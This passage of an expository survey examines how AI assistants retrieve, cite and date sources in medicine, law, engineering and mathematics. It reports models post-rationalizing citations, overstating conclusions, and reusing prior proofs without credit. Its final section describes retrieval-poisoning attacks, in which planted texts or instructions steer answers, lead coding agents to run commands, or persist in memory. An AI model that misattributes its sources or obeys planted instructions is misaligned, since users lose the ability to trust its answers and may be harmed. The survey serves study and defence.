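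*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial that followed 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had help from a language model and others didn't. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. The trial tested the model's help as a whole, not retrieval. With so few failures in either group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

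### Legal research tools

Retrieval can fail on legal questions in the same ways as on the dose question. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a client can still appeal. The search may miss the statute that sets the deadline. The model may mistake the judge's summary of the losing side's argument for the court's decision. Or it may find a ruling from a state whose law doesn't govern the case. This last error is easy to overlook because the ruling is real and the summary of it is accurate.

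Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University provide the usual baseline in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote and preregistered over 200 legal questions, put them to GPT-4 and three commercial research tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so an answer could fail even if every case it cited was real.

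Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Legal publishers built these products around professional collections of law, so access to authoritative text was not enough to make them reliable. The results describe the products of 2024, and their makers have had more than two years to improve them. Outsiders have trouble checking whether they did because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, legal AI companies restrict the use of their products much more tightly than is common in other fields.

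### Building codes and engineering standards

Engineering standards are harder to search than most guidelines. A rule may depend on a figure, a table and a definition in three different chapters, and a system that cuts the document into passages separates them. *GEMS-RAG* (2026) builds a network that links each rule to the figures and other provisions it depends on. It also splits drawings into their parts, so that a search can find a single labelled dimension. On MUTCD, the American manual for road signs and markings, this produced better answers than retrieval systems that use only text or treat each figure as a single image.

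That comparison is between search methods, so it supports better search but doesn't establish that retrieval beats a model's memory. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025), which is about building codes, also stresses that the result depends heavily on search quality. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) offers a way to test models on Hong Kong's fire code, with questions on topics such as escape routes and sprinklers. Two experts reviewed each question, and the benchmark includes only questions both considered valid.

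An assistant might retrieve a rule and read it accurately, yet the rule might not apply to the user's case. For example, it might find a rule on staircase width that covers only new buildings, when the user is renovating an old one.

Often the assistant can't read the standard. ASTM, an American organisation, funds its work by selling the technical standards it publishes. Governments often make such a standard part of the law by naming it without reproducing its text, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) explains. A builder may then have to obey a rule behind a paywall.

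UpCodes, a company that puts building codes online, posted such standards for free, and ASTM sued. In April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to order UpCodes to remove them while the case continues. The court thought the posting was likely fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026). It expected little harm to ASTM's sales and gave weight to the public's access to the law. Another appeals court had already protected a nonprofit that posted such standards, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

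These rulings only partly help an assistant, because they concern American law, the UpCodes case is not over, and standards that no government has adopted remain for sale. UpCodes also posts only the editions that are part of the law, which are usually not the latest, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The adopted edition is right for someone complying with a local code, but perhaps not for an engineer who wants current practice. An assistant that can't open the edition it needs should say so, since its memory of a paywalled standard may come from summaries and forum posts.

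### Quoting approved text or paraphrasing it

A system can avoid some misreadings by showing the source's own words. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that does this, built for University College London Hospital. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picks the question's topic from a fixed list. It then receives the guideline on that topic with numbered lines, and replies only with the numbers of the relevant lines. The doctor sees those lines exactly as the hospital wrote them.

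On six guidelines, the chatbot returned every line that the researchers had marked as relevant. But on average only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant, and for questions about a hot, swollen joint only 10% were. The guidelines averaged 47 lines, so a model can easily find every relevant line by returning too many. Seven doctors who tried the chatbot considered 82% of its answers to set questions satisfactorily complete, and found one major omission in 39 answers. Getting three answers took an average of 34 seconds with the chatbot and 90 seconds by hand.

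Exact quotation can still give the wrong answer. In the paper's sample prompt, the question is how to define a hypertensive emergency, which is very high blood pressure with organ damage. The sample reply instead gives the number of the next line, which defines hypertensive *urgency*, the same condition without organ damage. This may just be a numbering mistake in the example, but a doctor shown that line would read approved text about a less dangerous condition.

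Wording can matter a great deal in medicine. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* describes a test in which ChatGPT answered patients' questions from the websites of the NHS and an asthma charity. The researchers noticed that experts had worded the standard advice on asthma attacks with extreme care, which a paraphrase could lose. They would not send generated answers to patients without an expert's review.

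Quotation also makes it clearer who is responsible for an error. The people who approved the text are responsible if it is wrong, while a correct but irrelevant result is a search error. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which covers European medical device rules, explains that taking answers from a pre-approved collection simplifies a chatbot's technical documentation because each response has a traceable source. The developer still has to validate how the chatbot matches questions to answers. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that searches a controlled database, was the first to be certified in Europe's Class IIb for supporting diagnosis and treatment.

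The main drawback of retrieval is that its answers are less useful. The doctors who tried the hospital chatbot wanted to know why it had chosen those lines, and the lines alone didn't explain this. Patients have a harder time, because with only a quoted label they must work out for themselves whether four hours have passed or how many tablets they have taken since yesterday. Kousar and colleagues tried a simple program that extracts doses and times from a question and applies fixed rules. It could handle only 38 of the 230 questions, and got about a third of those right. Ordinary questions are too varied for fixed rules, so something has to interpret them.

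Paraphrasing from a guideline doesn't guarantee a helpful answer either. The system in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 on eye care questions (both scored 0.63) but scored lower for communication (0.42 versus 0.56). The paper suggests that retrieval made the system's style rigid.

Ive and colleagues compared their chatbot with searching by hand, not with a version that paraphrases, so the experiment can't show whether quoting or paraphrasing is safer. Copyright may also determine the choice for some standards, because a publisher is more likely to object to long quotations than to a short summary. But a reader can't check the rule from a summary.

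Where quoting is allowed, an assistant can keep the approved text separate from its own reasoning. For the 45 kg adult, it could show the NHS tablet counts and weight warning unchanged, then explain in its own words that the warning applies at this weight and that a pharmacist can advise on a lower dose. If the person hasn't mentioned their weight, the assistant should ask for it first.

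## Citations and records of origin

A reader can check an answer against its source only if the assistant identifies the source correctly. An auditor needs to check four things, and an answer can pass some of these checks and fail others.

| Test | Question for the auditor | How the paracetamol answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | The assistant cites a leaflet that nobody published |
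| Support | Does the source back the claim? | The leaflet allows eight tablets a day, but the answer allows ten |
| Reliance | Did the answer come from the source? | The model recalls the dose from memory, then adds a link to the leaflet |
| Version | Which edition did the assistant use? | The publisher has changed the leaflet since the assistant read it |

An answer can pass all four and still not fit the person, as with the 45 kg adult. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats fit as a separate question for the same reason.

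### Invented references

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists, because anyone can look it up. The best-known failures are in court filings. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving such material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

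Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. In one entry in Charlotin's database, a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

The number of cases seems to be falling, though probably by less than it appears. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, and reports that Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But the database has grown by 936 cases since early May, when it listed 1,398. That is more than the last three quarters' total of 928, so Charlotin must still be adding older cases, and the recent counts will probably rise.

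Invented references also appear in scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several indexes for the titles of 111 million references. Some real titles never match, so they used the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later rise to invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The researchers estimate that four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When biology preprints with unmatched references were later published in journals, 85% of those references remained.

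*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* study that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues also found an increase, but their rate for biomedical articles is equivalent to about one invented reference for every seven papers, dozens of times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. The *Lancet* study counted only references it identified as fabricated, so it probably missed some, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which may include other errors that became more common over the same years.

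### Whether the source supports the claim

Searching the web before answering largely prevents invented sources. In an early medical test described by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, four of five models made up a significant share of the web addresses they cited, but the fifth, which searched first, did not. But a real source may still not support the claim. Charlotin labels false quotations and misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones, and a court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

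The usual baseline for how often cited sources support a model's answers comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the pages the model cited. Across seven models and 800 medical questions, the cited pages didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements had no support.

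Newer models still have this problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions, then opened the cited pages. A judge model decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
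| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about the claim. The scoring in the last column may be too strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

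A conclusion can also be too strong even when it has some support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report that favoured one way of generating images over the method behind Stable Diffusion. One of the papers it cited found that people preferred the newer model's pictures. But the report left out a table in the same paper, in which that model scored lower than Stable Diffusion on a standard test.

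To measure such overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent collect evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents and another collect evidence against it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (accurate) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 45–54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

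GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading full documents can help, but Luna overstated its conclusions less than most of the other systems did, so unread pages only partly explain the overstatement. An auditor should also read beyond the supporting sentence, because a qualification such as the NHS's weight warning may be elsewhere on the page.

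### Whether the answer came from the source

A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to write the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write it. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. They call this behaviour post-rationalization.

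The finished answer looks the same in both cases, so experimenters have to change the input and see what happens to the citation:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage, it is probably matching words and not evidence.

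Wallat and colleagues tried this with Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run with nothing planted. The control matters most for passages the model had already cited. If any citation of the passage counts, the control rate is 100%, so a high rate after planting does not show that planting had an effect. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, and the planted words attracted 9% to 15% of citations on questions about Wikipedia articles and 3% on those about other web text.

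In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article on Ledger was still in its input. Three search agents trained to give correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from.

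Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in this test. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, that passage contains the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages may simply be following that instruction. The test shows that citations can follow wording, but it can't establish how often the answer came from memory.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) removed one document at a time to find which one changed the model's decision most, then asked the model to name that document. The model's answers were too unreliable to use, so an auditor can't identify the most influential document by asking the model. The list of citations may also be incomplete. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims unsupported by the cited pages were supported by search results that the agent never cited.

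Whether the model relied on the page it cites may not matter much to someone checking a single fact, because a page that supports the answer is a good reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. It matters more to the people who run the assistant. If the model recalls the paracetamol dose and then adds the NHS link, its answer may stay the same when the NHS changes the page. The people who run the assistant can test for this by giving the model an altered copy of the page, as in the ClashEval experiment.

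### Which version the assistant used

A citation that is accurate when the assistant writes it can be wrong a month later. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. The corrected version reports that about 0.14% were fabricated and attributes the earlier figure to errors in how the audit extracted and classified citations. The two versions have nearly the same subject, so a reader could easily cite the wrong one.

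For code, the most precise record is a commit hash. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, computes this string from a project's files and history, so any change produces a different hash. Because the code on a project's main branch can change, a link needs the commit hash to lead to the code the assistant read. Guidelines and web pages rarely have an equivalent, so their record needs the edition or publication date, the date the assistant read them, and preferably a saved copy.

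A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a hospital that runs a hundred programs can search the programs' SBOMs instead of asking each supplier. But the tools that generate SBOMs mostly read package files, so they miss copied and rewritten functions, just as vulnerability warnings do.

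Suppose an agent needs the `ten-ways-to-sleep` function and copies `slugify` from the web framework Django instead of writing its own. A record might look like this, with invented hashes and test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | `slugify`, in `django/utils/text.py` |
| Version | Django 5.2, commit `3c1f…9ab2` |
| Retrieved | 4 December 2026 |
| Hash of the copied text | `71d0…e45c` |
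| Who checked the original | Django's reviewers and its test suite |
| Changes | Removed the option to keep non-English letters |
| Checks after the change | 12 project tests passed; no human review |
| Licence | BSD 3-Clause; notice saved in `licenses/django.txt` |

An auditor can compare the project's copy with the original and focus on the changes, which Django's reviewers never saw. As with source labels, the retrieval program should fill in the version, date and hash, because a model could invent them. If the model recalled the whole function from its weights, the record should list the original as "unknown", because nothing was fetched.

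### Old solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists many of Paul Erdős's problems on a website. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten of these problems and partial results on eleven more. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

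The searches were still valuable because they saved mathematicians from working on solved problems and, for Problem 515, gave them a stronger result than the one they wanted. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why people had missed the papers. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The solution to Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem, in a paper that uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Pommerenke solved Problem 1043 in a 1961 paper, but the solution is in a side comment between two theorems, and even a published review of the paper doesn't mention it.

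The announcement caused confusion because it treated Bloom's label as a fact about the literature, and because "found" can mean either locating a solution or devising one. An author and year beside each solution would have prevented this. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, handles the label more carefully. It lists the proof status of Erdős Problem 7 as "not-recorded", which leaves open the possibility that a proof exists.

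In other cases, a model wrote the proof itself, but someone had already published one. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes and received an elegant argument. It was the same proof that Noga Alon had posted online nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned him. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it had any information about the question, it named Alon's paper.

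On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted about Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). AI proofs of several more problems followed in January 2026, with versions in Lean, which can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. One of these problems, Problem 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

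These rediscoveries are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a community list of AI work on Erdős problems has 81 problems where AI worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. Someone later found such literature for 24 of them, about 30%. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a project on Banach spaces, a topic in analysis, that produced 126 full solutions and found that the literature had already answered another 140 questions.

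A search cannot prove that a result is new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user known for finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none, but it acknowledges that one may exist. The accurate claim is that a particular search on a particular date found no earlier proof.

### Licences for reproduced code

Alon deserves credit for his proof even if a model rewrites it in different words. Reusing code may also create a legal duty. Permissive licences such as MIT and BSD let anyone reuse code, even in commercial products, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to make the program's source available under the same licence. Other people generally have no permission to copy code published without a licence.

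An agent that copies a function from a repository can also copy its license notice. A model that reproduces the function from its weights will usually omit the notice and may not be able to name the project. The user may still have to include the notice, because that depends mainly on whether the output copies protected expression, not on whether the user knew its source.

Copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods, so a ten-line function that could hardly be written any other way may have little protection. A 200-line passage that keeps the original's structure and comments probably has much more. The threshold varies between countries, and the law on model output is still developing.

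Some coding assistants compare their suggestions with public code and show any matching project and its licence. The comparison catches close copies but can miss one with renamed variables. A match on a very common helper function may be a coincidence.

Replacing a package with a private copy doesn't remove the licence. If an agent reads a library's source and writes a close adaptation, as in Karpathy's proposal to "yoink" functions, the library's licence terms may still apply. For BSD code, that would mean keeping a short notice. For GPL code, a company that distributes its program might have to release the program's source.

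### What a complete record can't prove

A good record shows who checked what, but the check may have been wrong. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could have come with a perfect record, including its author and the exact versions of Lean and nanoda that accepted it. LiteLLM's malicious October release also had a genuine signature.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he knows a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Few people could meet that standard for everything they rely on, and a well-tested checker is a better authority than most. But Friedman is right that accepting a checker's certificate is different from understanding a proof.

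Records are most useful after someone discovers a mistake. Once the bug in Lean's kernel became public, anyone who had recorded which version checked a proof could tell whether to check it again. The record would not have revealed the bug before then.

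## Out-of-date and poisoned sources

An accurately recorded source can still be wrong. A text becomes outdated when a library's maintainers rename a function, a journal withdraws a paper, or a new trial overturns a treatment. In the cost formula, an outdated text is usually a misfit that the assistant is likely to miss (a high $u$), because nothing in the text shows the change. A poisoned text was wrong from the start, because someone planted it for a model or a program to find.

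### Library functions that have changed

Code is a convenient test of whether models keep up with changes, because outdated code often fails to run. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas, all from versions released after December 2023. They asked 11 models trained before then to write a short example using each changed function. Every prompt described the change, and some also included the function's full documentation.

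Of the examples that attempted the new usage, 42.6% ran successfully with only the description and 66.4% with the documentation. The benefit of the documentation depended on the kind of change. The table shows how many examples from GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the test, attempted the new usage and ran.

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and a self-check |
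|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated or removed (45) | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Name, inputs or output modified (128) | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| Function newly added (97) | 34 | 68 | 79 |
| All changes (270) | 153 | 195 | 215 |

Documentation doubled the number of working examples for new functions, which could not have been in the model's training data, but it didn't help with modified functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what the model learned in training. For the last column, the model reasoned through the task first, then checked its code against the documentation and corrected it. This makes each answer longer and slower, but it seems worth doing when the code depends on a recent change.

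Newer models have similar trouble with recent library changes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that used LangChain, a fast-changing toolkit for building applications on language models. Three of the program's import lines didn't work with the current version. One imported the right PDF reader from its old location, `langchain.document_loaders`, but the maintainers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

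Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that looks up the current documentation, writes the program, tests whether its imports work and corrects the errors. It reduced library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6% across five models, including GPT-5. They chose libraries that change unusually often, and stable libraries would probably cause fewer errors to begin with.

A failed import is easy to notice, and a coding agent can read the error message and search again. But a changed default may cause no error. For example, argon2-cffi switched its default to a different hashing variant, and an assistant working from the old manual would describe the old one.

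### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or withdraw, papers, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Copies saved beforehand keep the original text, with no sign of the retraction.

Language models identify few retracted papers from their training alone. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without web access on 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The best, GPT OSS 120B, identified only 29 as retracted. Their answers often included the explanation that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so the answers were apparently based on the supplied text rather than on training data. The models did better on three papers from another set that had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, identifying the retraction in eight of nine attempts.

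Access to a search engine is not enough either. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) reports a mid-2025 test in which nine free tools attempted five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, from writing an overview of the topic to explaining the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on their own databases, which aren't regularly updated with new retractions.

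A tool that rarely uses retracted papers may still be unreliable. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote questions based on the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in about 46 of them. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 of its answers.

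In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tried four research tools on questions about 21 retracted papers. Consensus used 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction, according to a repost by beSpacific. Some of the companies have since begun to fix this. Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that users' own PDF uploads remain a gap. A researcher who saved a paper before its retraction and uploads it today gives the assistant a copy without the notice, so the assistant has to look up the paper's status separately.

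### Superseded guidelines

Old guidelines also stay in circulation after their publishers replace them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug after it lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. An assistant that retrieved the previous edition would find a clear recommendation from a respected body, with no sign that it no longer applied.

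Supplying the current guideline can correct a model that would otherwise follow an old one. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports that, without a supplied guideline, GPT-4 mostly followed the World Health Organization's 2015 advice on hepatitis B. When researchers gave it the latest guideline, it consistently followed the new advice.

It is less clear whether models favour old advice in general. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and their responses matched the older answers better. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found the opposite for guidelines. The models' accuracy on earlier editions was only about 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. The two studies drew their questions from different kinds of documents, and the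 result probably also depends on how long before the end of training the advice changed. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model to identify the edition in force.

A hospital can test its own assistant with a method from *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). The assistant answers each question three times, first from memory, then with the earlier recommendation, and finally with both the earlier recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline. If it still gives the old advice the third time, better search won't help, because the assistant already has the new evidence and isn't applying it.

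### Hardness theorems that lost their assumption

In October 2026 a result in theoretical computer science removed the support for many published conclusions without exposing a mistake in any of their proofs. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. This minimum would double each time a certain fixed number of variables was added.

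OpenAI's AI refuted ETH with an algorithm that, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. For large $n$, the exponent is smaller than $cn$ for any fixed $c$, so ETH is false. A stronger hypothesis, SETH, implies ETH and is therefore false too.

Researchers had used both hypotheses to prove that other problems are hard. One of these problems is to find, among $n$ lists of zeros and ones, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about $n^2$ comparisons, and by a known theorem, no method is substantially faster if SETH is true. The theorem is still correct, and a Lean version would still pass the checker. But it now rests on a false assumption, so it gives no reason to believe that a faster method is impossible, although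 that may still be true.

An assistant that retrieves the old paper and repeats only its conclusion would now mislead someone who asks whether a faster method could exist. Even before October, the conclusion was overstated without the condition "if SETH is true". People believed such hypotheses largely because many researchers had failed to find faster algorithms. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives the same reason for believing a similar conjecture, in a passage drafted two years earlier, but notes that this reason "is not mathematical evidence".

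The assistant could also overreact to the news. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), far more than any computer could store. So the refutation is no reason to change the software people use on 3-SAT problems today.

### A standard reaffirmed after a new attack

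On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind two NIST cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An assistant that had recommended these standards the day before would then have needed to check whether they were still safe.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the new attack on lattice cryptography standards needs far more computation than the best existing attacks, which are already impractical. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions. The attack scales much better than earlier ones as the size of each component, $n$, increases, but the standards keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's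 lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also explains that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography.

Three days after the announcement, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

The attack and the 3-SAT algorithm are both improvements for extremely large inputs. The hardness theorems were about how difficulty grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, so the 3-SAT result took away their support. A cryptography standard only has to be secure at the sizes people use, and the new attack doesn't threaten security at those sizes.

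The standards also have an owner, NIST, so from 3 December an assistant could answer a question about ML-KEM with a dated statement from NIST. Nobody is responsible for all the papers that assumed ETH, so authors and readers have to work out for themselves which conclusions have other support. NIST has an interest in defending its standards, which makes CIRG's separate assessment valuable. CIRG also expects the attack to improve soon, so an assistant that cites NIST's statement should give its date and look for a newer one.

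### Ways to catch outdated sources

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the edition and date | Text that is obviously old | New pages that repeat old advice |
| Set an expiry date | Text that nobody has reviewed for a long time | Changes before the expiry date |
| Check for retractions and deprecations | Withdrawals that someone has recorded | Errors nobody has reported, and correct proofs with false assumptions |
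| Name a maintainer | New evidence that takes judgment to assess | Changes that the maintainer overlooks or is slow to accept |
| List the assumptions | Results that depend on something now known to be false | Assumptions that the author didn't state |

A single expiry period for a whole collection is a poor choice, because drug recommendations tend to need updating sooner than other medical advice. Expired text may still be right, as with the NHS Fife leaflet, so an assistant that discarded it automatically could lose good advice. Expiry works better as a signal for human review.

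A system has to check for retractions when the assistant answers, or at least every day. If it checks a paper only when adding it to the collection, it will miss any later retraction. Checking at answer time means looking up every cited paper in an outside database, which adds a little time to each answer.

A list of each paper's assumptions would have flagged the papers that assumed ETH, but a retraction check would not have, because a journal has no reason to withdraw a correct proof. In Lean, ETH has to be listed as an assumption of any theorem that depends on it, so a program could find all such theorems in a library. In ordinary papers, the assumption may appear in the theorem but not in the abstract, and later papers may cite the conclusion without it.

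No check will catch every change in time, so it helps if people can replace an artifact quickly. CIRG recommends designing systems so that one cryptographic scheme can replace another, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. If a new attack breaks one scheme, the other may still protect the data.

### How planted text reaches an answer

A search engine ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a close match can still be false. For poisoning to work, a planted text must rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model must accept its false claim. Models often accept false passages, especially plausible ones.

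The best-known early experiment is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. Five planted texts per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (2026). Some of the collections contained millions of texts, but their size gave little protection because the system passed only five passages to the model, and the planted texts could fill all five places.

The attacker does have to choose the questions in advance. Covering 1,000 questions at this rate would take 5,000 planted texts, and the people who run the collection would be more likely to notice that many.

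More recent attacks use fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question, so genuine passages can appear beside it. Its retrieval measure counts any planted document, including one meant for another question, so it may overstate how often the right one is retrieved. Attackers can also have a language model write the text, which, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026), removes the odd wording that gave away some earlier attacks.

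Planted text can contain instructions as well as false facts. This is particularly dangerous for coding agents, which might run a harmful command if they follow a poisoned page of documentation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that attackers can plant content in an agent's stored memory, where it may affect later sessions.

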